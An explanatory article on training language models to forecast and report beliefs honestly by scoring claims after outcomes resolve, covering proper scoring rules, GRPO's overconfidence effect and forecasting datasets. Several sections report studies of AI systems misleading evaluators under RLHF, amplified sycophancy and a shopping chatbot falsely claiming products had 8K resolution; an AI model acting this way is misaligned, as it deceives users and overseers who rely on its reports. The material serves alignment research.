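# Training AI honesty on forecasts and claims that can be checked later

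## What delayed verification is and why it might help with honesty

Delayed verification means training an AI system by recording its statements and scoring them later, when someone can check whether they were true. Developers mostly apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and usually to their forecasts. A model states how likely an event is, and developers reward or penalise that estimate once they know whether the event happened. Most work so far has aimed to produce better forecasters, but the method is also relevant to an older problem in AI safety, which is how to train a model to say what it believes when the people training it know less than it does.

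Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust its behaviour, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader gives it a score (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Language models often receive only one reward, at the end of a long answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes an algorithm that handles this by comparing answers. The model writes many answers to one question, the grader scores each, and the algorithm makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 31 of 32 answers to a hard problem are wrong, the algorithm strongly reinforces the one right answer.

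The source of this number matters a great deal. Software can compute it for a mathematics problem by comparing the answer with a known solution, or for code by running tests. For most other answers, developers have relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a second model to predict those choices and use its score as the reward. An AI's overseers are the people who judge its outputs and set its rewards, and any systems they use to do so.

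### Two kinds of reporter

Overseers can reward an AI only for answers they believe are true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked out the consequences with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault's security system and predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. After some sequences, the camera would still show what looks like the diamond even though a thief had swapped it for a fake. A model that predicts this footage correctly presumably represents the swap internally. So the developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on cases simple enough for people to tell what happened.

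Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the same footage and answers with that. When the person is right, both reporters give the same answer and get the same reward. When the person is wrong, the human simulator gets more reward because it reproduces the person's mistake.

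Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the maximum reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The theorem concerns ideal agents, which no real model is, but experiments with real models are consistent with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human feedback raised people's approval without necessarily raising correctness, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before. When the experimenters used a reward without the original's flaws, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, which is fairly good evidence that the original reward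 caused the problem.

A simple condition covers sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief. Let A be 1 when an answer endorses the belief and 0 when it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes towards high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that for small β

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r),

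where the covariance runs over the answers that the model would have given before this training. It is positive when agreeing answers earn more, on average, than correcting ones. Their experiments found gaps of this kind to be common. The effect almost vanishes for a model that is sure of its facts whatever the user thinks, because such a model produces hardly any agreeing answers for training to amplify.

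*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference data and found that people favoured validating answers only somewhat. Ties were common, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Human preferences therefore reward flattery in some cases but not in general. The argument for delayed verification requires only that such cases exist and that overseers cannot find all of them.

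### How an outcome separates the two

Christiano and colleagues observe that true labels for cases people could not judge would favour the direct translator, though they doubt that better labels are enough in the worst case. Delayed verification provides such labels by waiting until later events show what was true.

Suppose a town elects a mayor next month. The overseer hasn't followed the town's politics but has a feeling that the incumbent will win. The model has read the local polls and estimates a 70% chance that the challenger will win. If the overseer grades the answer today, "the incumbent" always gets the reward. If the overseer waits for the count and the model's estimate is sound, "the challenger" gets the reward about 70% of the time and "the incumbent" about 30%. Delayed grading therefore rewards a direct translator, which would answer "the challenger", more often than a human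 simulator, which would answer "the incumbent", and nobody has to know the result when the model answers.

A challenger with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten, and training on that result pushes the model in the wrong direction. Levy makes the same point with a die. The correct probability of a six is 1/6, but however the die lands, some more extreme forecast would have scored better on that roll. The truthful answer does better only on average over many questions. Naming only the likely winner also hides the 70% probability, so developers ask for a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score.

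Working systems follow this outline. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live events, stores the question, the time, the model's searches and their results, and the final probability. At a scheduled later time, it tries to retrieve the outcome and then fills in the reward. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses events that had already happened and splits the work between two models. The predictor, the model being trained, reads only material dated no later than the forecast. The resolver, a separate model that stays unchanged during training, reads later news to establish what happened. It can still make mistakes, but it doesn't see the forecast and so can't be swayed by it.

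A related method simulates outcomes instead of waiting for them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a language model playing the shopper. When the shopper rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did. When the shopper gave the rating after seeing how the purchase turned out, both satisfaction and value rose. Because a model also simulated the outcomes, the experiment is better evidence about when to ask for feedback than about learning from real events.

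### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is being right. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate the two, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. The benchmark counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer more formally, as the one that the model's own beliefs make most probable. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, and it can also be right while being dishonest, for instance when it tells overseers what they want to hear and they happen to be correct.

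Checking an answer against the outcome measures only its accuracy, so the connection with honesty is indirect. Over many questions, a model that reports its best estimate should outscore the same model reporting something else, so rewarding accuracy also encourages honesty on the rewarded questions. Friedl and colleagues prove a strong form of this claim. In suitable environments, an agent with enough capability and information answers honestly exactly when its answers are true.

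A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. Levy tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and found that events it gave a 60 to 70% chance happened only about half the time. Training can narrow such gaps. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Turtel and colleagues reduced their model's average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from about 22 percentage points to about 10. But a calibrated forecaster can still withhold information. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated over the year, even if they sometimes see a storm on the radar and don't mention it.

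Resolution is when someone establishes a question's answer under criteria fixed in advance. The horizon is the time between the forecast and resolution, about a month for the mayoral election. Turtel and colleagues used horizons from days to several weeks.

### Claims to check now, later or never

For the purposes of training, claims fall into three groups according to when a check becomes available.

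An overseer can check some claims immediately, such as whether a proof passes a proof checker, whether a program passes its tests, or how tall a mountain is. Others can be checked only later, such as who will win an election, how a court will rule, or whether a pump will break down this quarter. Levy describes forecasting as a grey zone of verifiability, because the outcome is unknown when the model answers but becomes known later.

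The remaining claims answer never-resolving questions, meaning questions that will never get a check that could serve as a training label. Examples include whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, whether an intruder read certain files and left no trace, and whether a minister believed a speech. Each question seems to have an answer, and a capable model might have a well-founded opinion about it. Overseers would often like to hear that opinion, but they would struggle to tell whether the model was reporting it honestly or just saying something plausible.

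Which claims can be checked changes over time. Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to show how a hidden fact becomes observable. In the 1840s, astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet existed, and they calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Nobody in 1800 could have known which questions about the solar system would later be answered.

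Questions must also resolve soon enough to be used in training. A question about the year 2060 will resolve far too late to train any model now in use. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) puts the practical limit for training on true outcomes at roughly one year. For longer forecasts, it predicts that developers will have no such outcomes and will rely on human feedback, informed by what they have learned from shorter forecasts.

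### The hope and what it requires

Delayed verification trains a model on claims that can be checked later, in the hope that it will also truthfully report its beliefs on questions that never resolve. Nobody will be able to score whether those beliefs are accurate. The hope depends on transfer, meaning that training changes the model's behaviour on kinds of question it did not include. A model that has answered thousands of questions from its own best estimate may answer the next one the same way, whether or not the answer will be checked. It may instead learn to forecast carefully when its answer will be checked and to please the overseer when it won't be.

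A 2026 version of the idea has a more concrete target. Developers can already train a model to repeat the current expert consensus or to give the answer the user will like. The proposal would instead reward the answer that people will agree on after more evidence has come in. For advice, the equivalent is the user's opinion in hindsight, after following it. This would extend delayed verification to questions that no single event decides, such as whether a new treatment does more good than harm. But a later consensus can also be mistaken, so it is a less firm standard than an election result.

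In either version the hope needs four conditions to hold:

1. The outcome does not depend on the overseer's opinion. A vote count meets this condition in most cases, and a second look by the same overseer does not.
2. The model cannot see the outcome before it answers. Otherwise it can earn the reward by looking up or remembering what happened.
3. The score gives the highest expected reward to a truthful report, including a truthful report of uncertainty.
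4. The habit carries over from questions that resolve to questions that never do.

Developers can design training to work towards an independent outcome, a hidden answer and a sound score. Carry-over is harder to secure because it depends on what the model has learned. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce an evaluation simulator even when every evaluation during training is correct. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions and the training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others.

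## Choosing claims that will be settled and recording the outcome

The wording of a question largely determines whether its outcome depends on the overseer's opinion. If the question is "Will the new transport policy be a success?", the overseer has to decide the answer next year. A more specific question would be "Will the city's buses carry more passengers in 2027 than in 2026, according to the transport authority's annual report?" The overseer would have almost nothing to decide, but the question is narrower than what they probably wanted to know. Question writers constantly give up breadth in this way to get an outcome that depends less on judgment.

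### Writing a question that can be scored

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the forecast of a yes/no event as

π̂ = P̂(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ.

Here Z is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no, I_t is the information the forecaster may use at time t, and τ is the resolution date. A question therefore needs a criterion that determines Z and a date that sets τ. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, also track the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Their example is a question from 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. The answer became yes on 14 March 2024, months before the deadline. The record needs that date because a forecaster who could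 read April's news would already know the answer.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give every question a background note, resolution criteria and a recorded answer. One example asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The background note explains that parliament is about to vote. The resolution criteria specify the source of truth (parliament's official announcement), the date (17 July, the day of the vote) and the form of the answer (the person's full name as it appears in the announcement). The recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

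That answer came from a live blog in *The Guardian*, although the criteria specify the parliament as the source. The difference hardly matters for the name of a prime minister, but first news reports and official records can disagree about a death toll or a company's profits, so it is worth recording both the source used and the source specified.

Public databases avoid some of this trouble because software can look up the figure without interpreting an article. Lee and colleagues recommend them as training data and note that ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, took about 4,000 questions from databases and 2,000 from prediction markets. The question writer still has to say which release of a figure counts, since statistics offices revise their estimates. Many economic indicators also rise and fall together, so a model learns much less from a thousand questions about one boom than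 from a thousand unrelated questions.

A question with perfect criteria is still useless for training if its answer is obvious in advance or impossible to anticipate. Lee and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking a model to forecast the event using only what people knew at various earlier dates. The results help the writer choose the question and the date to ask it.

### Prediction markets and news

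Prediction markets let people bet real or virtual money on future events. Each question comes with criteria for settling it, and the platform or its users decide the outcome, so researchers can collect settled questions with their outcomes. But there aren't many. According to Lee and colleagues, one earlier project selected about 3,700 training questions from several platforms, and another used about 10,000 from Polymarket.

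Each platform also reflects its users' interests. Chandak and colleagues observe that all of them have too much US politics. Polymarket also leans toward cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus toward technology, Kalshi toward sport, and Manifold toward its users' personal lives. Manifold has hosted questions such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?", which only the person asking can settle.

Yes/no questions can also reward bad reasoning. If a model predicts that a strike will end because it mixed up two unions, it still has a good chance of being right, and training then reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the answer. Lee and colleagues contrast this with mathematics and programming, where a model can rarely reach the right answer without sound steps. Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions. A model that reasons incorrectly about Ukrainian politics is unlikely to name Svyrydenko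 by chance.

Chandak and colleagues compared the formats by training the same model on three sets of equal size: 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, 20,000 open questions made from *Forbes* articles, and a half-and-half mixture. They scored open answers on a scale where higher is better and an answer given with zero confidence earns 0. On new open questions, the model scored −0.009 before training, 0.086 after training on the open set, 0.065 after the mixture and only 0.004 after the yes/no set. But training on open questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, and the mixture gave the best balance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of format, because the Manifold questions covered different subjects and went back five years, far enough that the model may have remembered some of their outcomes.

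### The OpenForesight pipeline

Chandak and colleagues used language models to write large numbers of open questions from published news. They collected 248,321 English-language articles dated June 2023 to April 2025, about three quarters of them from *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. DeepSeek-v3, an open-weight model, wrote up to three questions for each article and copied each answer from the text. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick did most of the filtering. The 52,183 questions that remained, 7% of the candidates, make up the OpenForesight training set.

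| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 744,963 | Nothing yet |
| Validity check | 295,274 | Questions that the article does not clearly answer, that look back at the past, or that had no definite answer by the publication date |
| Best question per article | 157,260 | Valid questions from an article that already supplies a better one |
| Repair of leaks | 150,500 | Questions whose wording still gives away the answer after rewriting |
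| Answer type | 62,279 | Questions with numerical answers |
| Resolution date | 52,183 | Questions that resolved before 2024 |

The validity check rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly confirm the proposed answer. The next stage discarded many usable questions so that no single article would supply several. Removing questions with numerical answers then eliminated more than half of what remained, including questions about vote shares and inflation rates, for which official sources are often excellent. Of the answers left, about 45% are people's names and 20% are places.

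To check the labels, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3-32B, each question and its source article. It answered 95% of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that the articles support the recorded answers, but this check can't detect a mistake in an article or a wrong resolution date.

Filtering the questions improved the training results. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to pick answers out of the question text. Training on 30,000 questions with only the leaks repaired made it better, and training on just 10,000 fully filtered questions made it better still. This is encouraging for delayed verification, because the whole training set cost about $2,200 to make and needed no human question writers.

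The researchers were stricter with the questions they used for testing. They began with 1,000 questions that a stronger model had written from articles in five other news outlets. They dropped the 15% that a model with web search could not reliably answer even after the event, along with any that the search showed had resolved before May 2025. They then read the rest themselves and rejected questions that had several correct answers, were of purely local interest, asked about settled facts, or came from an article that reported only a plan. This left 302 questions.

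### Replications and experiments

News questions usually concern events that haven't happened yet. Many research claims, by contrast, are already true or false when the model answers, but people can't check them until someone runs a study. That makes these claims more like the questions overseers most want answered honestly.

Replication is one such check, in which a second team repeats a published study with new data to see whether the finding holds. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers a competition the US nonprofit launched in 2025 for automated methods of predicting whether claims will replicate. Teams received the outcomes of past replications as training data and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The organisers scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome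 (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, which had 132 claims, but all 15 did in the second, which had 130. Of the fifth of claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate, 78% did, compared with 33% of the fifth they rated least likely. In the third round, which used 41 claims from a different project, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The replication rate was 52% in the first round, 55% in the second and 46% in the third, and the organisers suspect that some teams relied too much on the earlier rates. With only 41 claims, chance could also explain much of the drop.

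These outcomes have been hard to forecast. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared predictions for 70 studies and found a Brier score of 0.220 for prediction markets and 0.216 for a simple statistical measure, neither far below the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. Jones (2026) describes a large project in which people were right at most 76 to 78% of the time. She also notes that a small change in method can legitimately produce a different result. A recorded outcome therefore shows whether the replication succeeded, but not whether the original finding is true.

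Some researchers have already used replications in the way delayed verification requires. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained simple algorithmic traders on 402 replication outcomes and had them trade alongside people in markets on 30 more. The organisers had those 30 results but hadn't published them, so the traders couldn't look them up.

Experiments in AI research resolve faster. Lee and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who asked models which of two research ideas would do better on a standard test. Untrained models got about half right, as they would by guessing. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model that could also look up earlier papers got 77% right on 1,500 pairs from after its training cutoff. The outcomes of such experiments still involve some chance. *TasteVal* (2026), which asked models to predict the scores of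 machine-learning experiments from written descriptions, notes that a programmer can correctly implement the same description in several ways that give different scores.

Results in the natural sciences have been weaker. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the outcomes of experiments without web access, and found that they could not tell which of their own predictions were reliable. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into 17,429 questions for *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing the method behind an advance from four options, but 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date. Answering "no" to every date question would have scored 57%.

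Part of this failure may come from how the researchers made the questions. They wrote the "yes" questions from published findings and many of the "no" questions by altering such findings. In one pair, the "yes" question came from a finding that certain compounds strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a novel and narrow result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning is sensible for a question written in advance, but writing questions from published papers produces many narrow ones whose answer is "yes". The altered question was whether a method would show the same chemical preference without the stronger painkilling, and the recorded answer was "no". However, one study's result can't establish that no other laboratory found such a compound. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the yes/no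 questions they sampled to be sound, so most labels are probably usable, but a "no" of this kind is weaker evidence than an election result.

### Conjectures settled in 2026

A mathematical conjecture is true or false before anyone proves it, and a proof settles it without measurement error. Until recently, conjectures were poorly suited to delayed verification because they could stay open for decades. AI systems settled several famous ones in late 2026, so researchers could now score the probabilities that a model assigned to them in 2025.

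The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Any two corners of a polyhedron are joined by a shortest route along its edges, and the diameter is the length of the longest such route. The conjecture held that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected it to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof, with a version that can be verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the company released a proof of the sunflower conjecture on the same day, which is about how large a collection of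 sets can grow before some of them must overlap in a particular pattern.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample found by its model Claude, so the answer is no.

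Suppose a model had assigned probabilities to these three claims in June 2025 and its developers had stored them. The probabilities below are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| Claim | Invented probability, June 2025 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is true | 65% | False | 0.65² ≈ 0.42 |
| The sunflower conjecture is true | 80% | True | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
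| Every such operator has an invariant subspace | 40% | False | 0.40² = 0.16 |

The average is about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three claims are far too few to judge a forecaster, but even an expert overseer could not have graded any of these answers in 2025.

Mathematical claims need to be worded as carefully as a question about buses. The original Hirsch conjecture put the diameter at no more than n − d, and Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. A log entry that said only "the Hirsch conjecture" would not specify which version the model's claim was about. Similarly, mathematicians had counterexamples to the invariant subspace question for Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces, long before 2026. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore examined the formal statement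 as well as the proof. It confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, and the proof passed three separate checking programs.

A sensible criterion for settling a mathematical claim would require a computer-checked proof, because people can announce a result too early. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists more than a hundred OpenAI manuscripts and repeats the company's warning that some results without a formal version could have issues.

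A question writer must also choose between "Is this conjecture true?" and "Will someone settle this conjecture by the end of 2026?" Only the first tests the model's belief about the mathematics, but it can stay open until someone proves or disproves the conjecture, while the second will resolve by the deadline.

### Errors in the outcome record

News outlets sometimes report an event weeks after it happened. Each resolution date in OpenForesight is the earlier of the date the question-writing model proposed and the article's publication date. When the researchers searched for the true dates of their candidate test questions, about 70% of the recorded dates were within a month of the dates they found. For most of the others, the model could have read the answer in older articles and been rewarded for reading comprehension instead of forecasting. The researchers corrected for this in the test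 set but decided that doing the same for the training set would cost too much.

The opposite error is to record an answer too early. One OpenForesight question asks which country will host the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. The training articles end in April 2025, so the source article could only have reported a plan. Brazil did host the summit, but the rules for the test set would have excluded the question because a venue can change at the last minute.

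Ambiguous criteria can make the record wrong even when every report is accurate. If three companies invested in a start-up in July, "Which company invested in July?" has three right answers, but two of them will be recorded as mistakes. Other questions have no agreed criterion. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching, and suggest using a later, better-informed forecast as the label. That would allow training on many more questions, but the recorded outcome would again be an estimate.

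Open answers also need a grader that can recognise "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" and "Geoffrey Hinton" as the same answer. Chandak and colleagues used one small language model as the grader during training and a different one for testing, so that a model could not raise its test score by exploiting quirks of the training grader. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers agreed with the graders in more than 95% of the cases checked by hand.

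The effect of such errors on a truthful model depends on their pattern. Suppose that a claim has probability p of being true and that the record reverses the outcome at random with probability e. The record will then show "true" with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

With p = 90% and e = 5%, this comes to 86%. A model that learns from these records will do best by reporting 86%, so random errors make it slightly too cautious. Systematic errors are worse because training rewards the model for predicting them, as it does with the evaluation simulators of Friedl and colleagues. For example, the grader might always accept a famous name over an obscure one, or the record might always follow one newspaper's version of events. A developer who checks a random sample of outcomes by hand should therefore look at which kinds of answer the record gets wrong, as well as how many.

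## Scoring forecasts so that truthful probabilities earn the most

Once a question resolves, developers need a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. Some natural-looking formulas reward exaggeration, and one widely used training algorithm rewards it even when the formula is sound.

### The Brier score and the proof that it is proper

If a model states a probability q and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the Brier score is (q − y)². Lower scores are better, so developers use the negative of the score, or one minus the score, as the reward.

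Suppose the model believes the event has probability p. If it reports q, it expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and a loss of q² with probability 1 − p. Its expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting p gives a lower expected loss than any other report. This makes the Brier score strictly proper.

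In the mayoral election, the model believed the challenger had a 70% chance of winning. Its options look like this:

| Reported chance | Loss if the challenger wins | Loss if the challenger loses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The truthful report still has an expected loss of 0.21, because the election is uncertain. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, since one set may be less predictable. Small departures from the truth also add little to the expected loss. Reporting 65% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025, while the election result changes the actual loss by far more, so training needs many questions to correct a small distortion.

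The proof is about the model's belief, but training scores its reports against outcomes. If events that look alike to the model happen 60% of the time, training will pull its reports towards 60%, whatever it believed at first. A model that believes 60% but reports 70% receives the same loss as one that believes 70% and reports it.

A reward for correctness alone is much less informative. If the model earns 1 for naming the winner and 0 otherwise, its best choice is to name the challenger whether it is 51% or 99% sure the challenger will win. Any probability it also states has no effect on the reward, so training does nothing to keep that probability truthful.

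Scoring the plain distance between q and y is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30. Squaring the distance removes this advantage by penalising large misses much more heavily.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no limit. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to something false scores about −6.9, whereas the Brier loss cannot exceed 1. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained with the log score and kept forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the forecasting company Mantic found training more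 stable with the Brier score, possibly because bounded rewards make the updates less noisy.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is the algorithm that strengthens answers that beat their group's average. If answer i earns a reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

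Training changes the answer's likelihood in proportion to this advantage. The division keeps updates similar in size across questions. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is fixed, so rescaling the update does not change which answer training favours. But a forecasting question can resolve either way, and the division rescales the two possible updates by different amounts.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this makes forecasts overconfident. A short calculation with the Brier score shows why. Suppose the model's reports on a question lie close together around an average of q, and one answer reports q + d, where d is small. If the event happens, this answer earns about 2(1 − q)d more than the group's average. If it doesn't happen, the answer earns about 2qd less. When such events happen with frequency p, the average advantage without the division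 is

p × 2(1 − q)d − (1 − p) × 2qd = 2d(p − q).

Higher reports gain when q is below p and lose when q is above it, so the reports settle at p.

Now let s be the standard deviation of the reports in the group. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. After the division, the answer's advantage is d/s in one case and −d/s in the other, which averages to

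p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (d/s)(2p − 1).

The formula no longer includes the current report q. If p is above one half, raising the report keeps increasing the expected score until the report reaches 100%, and if p is below one half, reports fall to 0%.

For example, suppose the true frequency p is 70% and the model's reports have drifted up to about 80%. Without the division, a "yes" outcome pushes reports up with strength 0.4 and a "no" outcome pushes them down with strength 1.6. The "no" outcomes are rarer but have a larger total effect (0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 against 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28), so reports fall back towards 70%. With the division, both pushes have the same strength, so the more frequent "yes" outcomes move reports further up. The update is then proportional to 2p − 1, as it would be if developers had scored the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

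Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true frequency. With standard GRPO, the model gave every category a probability of either 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without the division. Both versions were on the right side of 50% about 75% of the time, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in calibration.

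They then trained a small language model on real laboratory results to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. The calibration error was 29 points when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and about 4 when it did not. Two other algorithms without this division also produced well-calibrated forecasts, which makes the division a convincing explanation for the overconfidence.

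Those experiments used the log score, but the same thing has happened with the Brier score on real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Standard GRPO had made the model's stated probabilities more extreme than its written reasoning supported. In one case, the model wrote that the chance of Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event was "almost zero", and then answered 0.000. In another, it wrote that it might be missing something but still gave a probability of 1.

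Removing the division caused some answers to mix Chinese with English or break off into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. These penalties do not depend on the stated probability, so a truthful forecast is still the best one.

Levy encountered the opposite failure, in which models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes, and had more success training small models to match prediction market prices. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that it weakens the results from outcome-based training. But the division should push forecasts to the extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain why a model would always answer 50%. Later projects successfully trained models on outcomes, using thousands of questions and no division, so the failure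 was probably due to scale or set-up. Market prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained on them earns the full reward only by matching the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

An open question, such as who will become prime minister, requires developers to score both a name and a probability. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that an answer given with probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the model believes its answer has probability p of being right, it expects

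p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is again q = p, and it earns p² on average. Since p² is larger for more probable answers, the model also does best by naming the answer it thinks most likely.

The expected score, p², is tiny when every answer is improbable. A model whose best guess has a 5% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.0025 if it reports that probability truthfully, barely more than the 0 it would get for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. It therefore has almost no incentive to look for a better guess, and training rarely gets a strong signal when an improbable answer turns out to be right.

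Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards when developing their model, OpenForecaster: accuracy, the Brier score, and the sum of the two. Rewarding accuracy alone produced such poor probabilities that the model's average Brier score fell below the 0 it would have earned by expressing no confidence in any answer. With the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Rewarding the sum reduced this to about 4% and produced more correct answers, while matching the Brier-only model's score.

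The added reward does not disturb the incentive to state a truthful probability. Accuracy adds 1 when the answer is right, or p on average, so the expected total is

p + p² − (q − p)².

The extra p depends on which answer the model names but not on the probability the model gives that answer, so the best value of q is still p. The 5% guess is now worth 0.0525 instead of 0.0025.

A bonus that depended on the stated probability would change the incentive. Suppose developers combined this score with ratings from people who like confident answers, and the ratings added 0.2 × q to the reward. The best report would then be p + 0.1, so a model with a belief of 70% should claim 80%. Developers who combine a proper score with human feedback therefore need to check whether the feedback favours particular probabilities.

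The "Unknown" answers were unhelpful but not dishonest, since the model had little idea what the right answer was. A proper score makes a truthful report the best one, but it may give a model little reason to find out more.

### Forecasting results after outcome training

Several projects have used these rewards to train language models on thousands of resolved questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) gave its model the most control over its evidence by letting it search the web during training, with filters to block material from after the forecast date. The other projects supplied news or research in advance.

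| Project | Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Log | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
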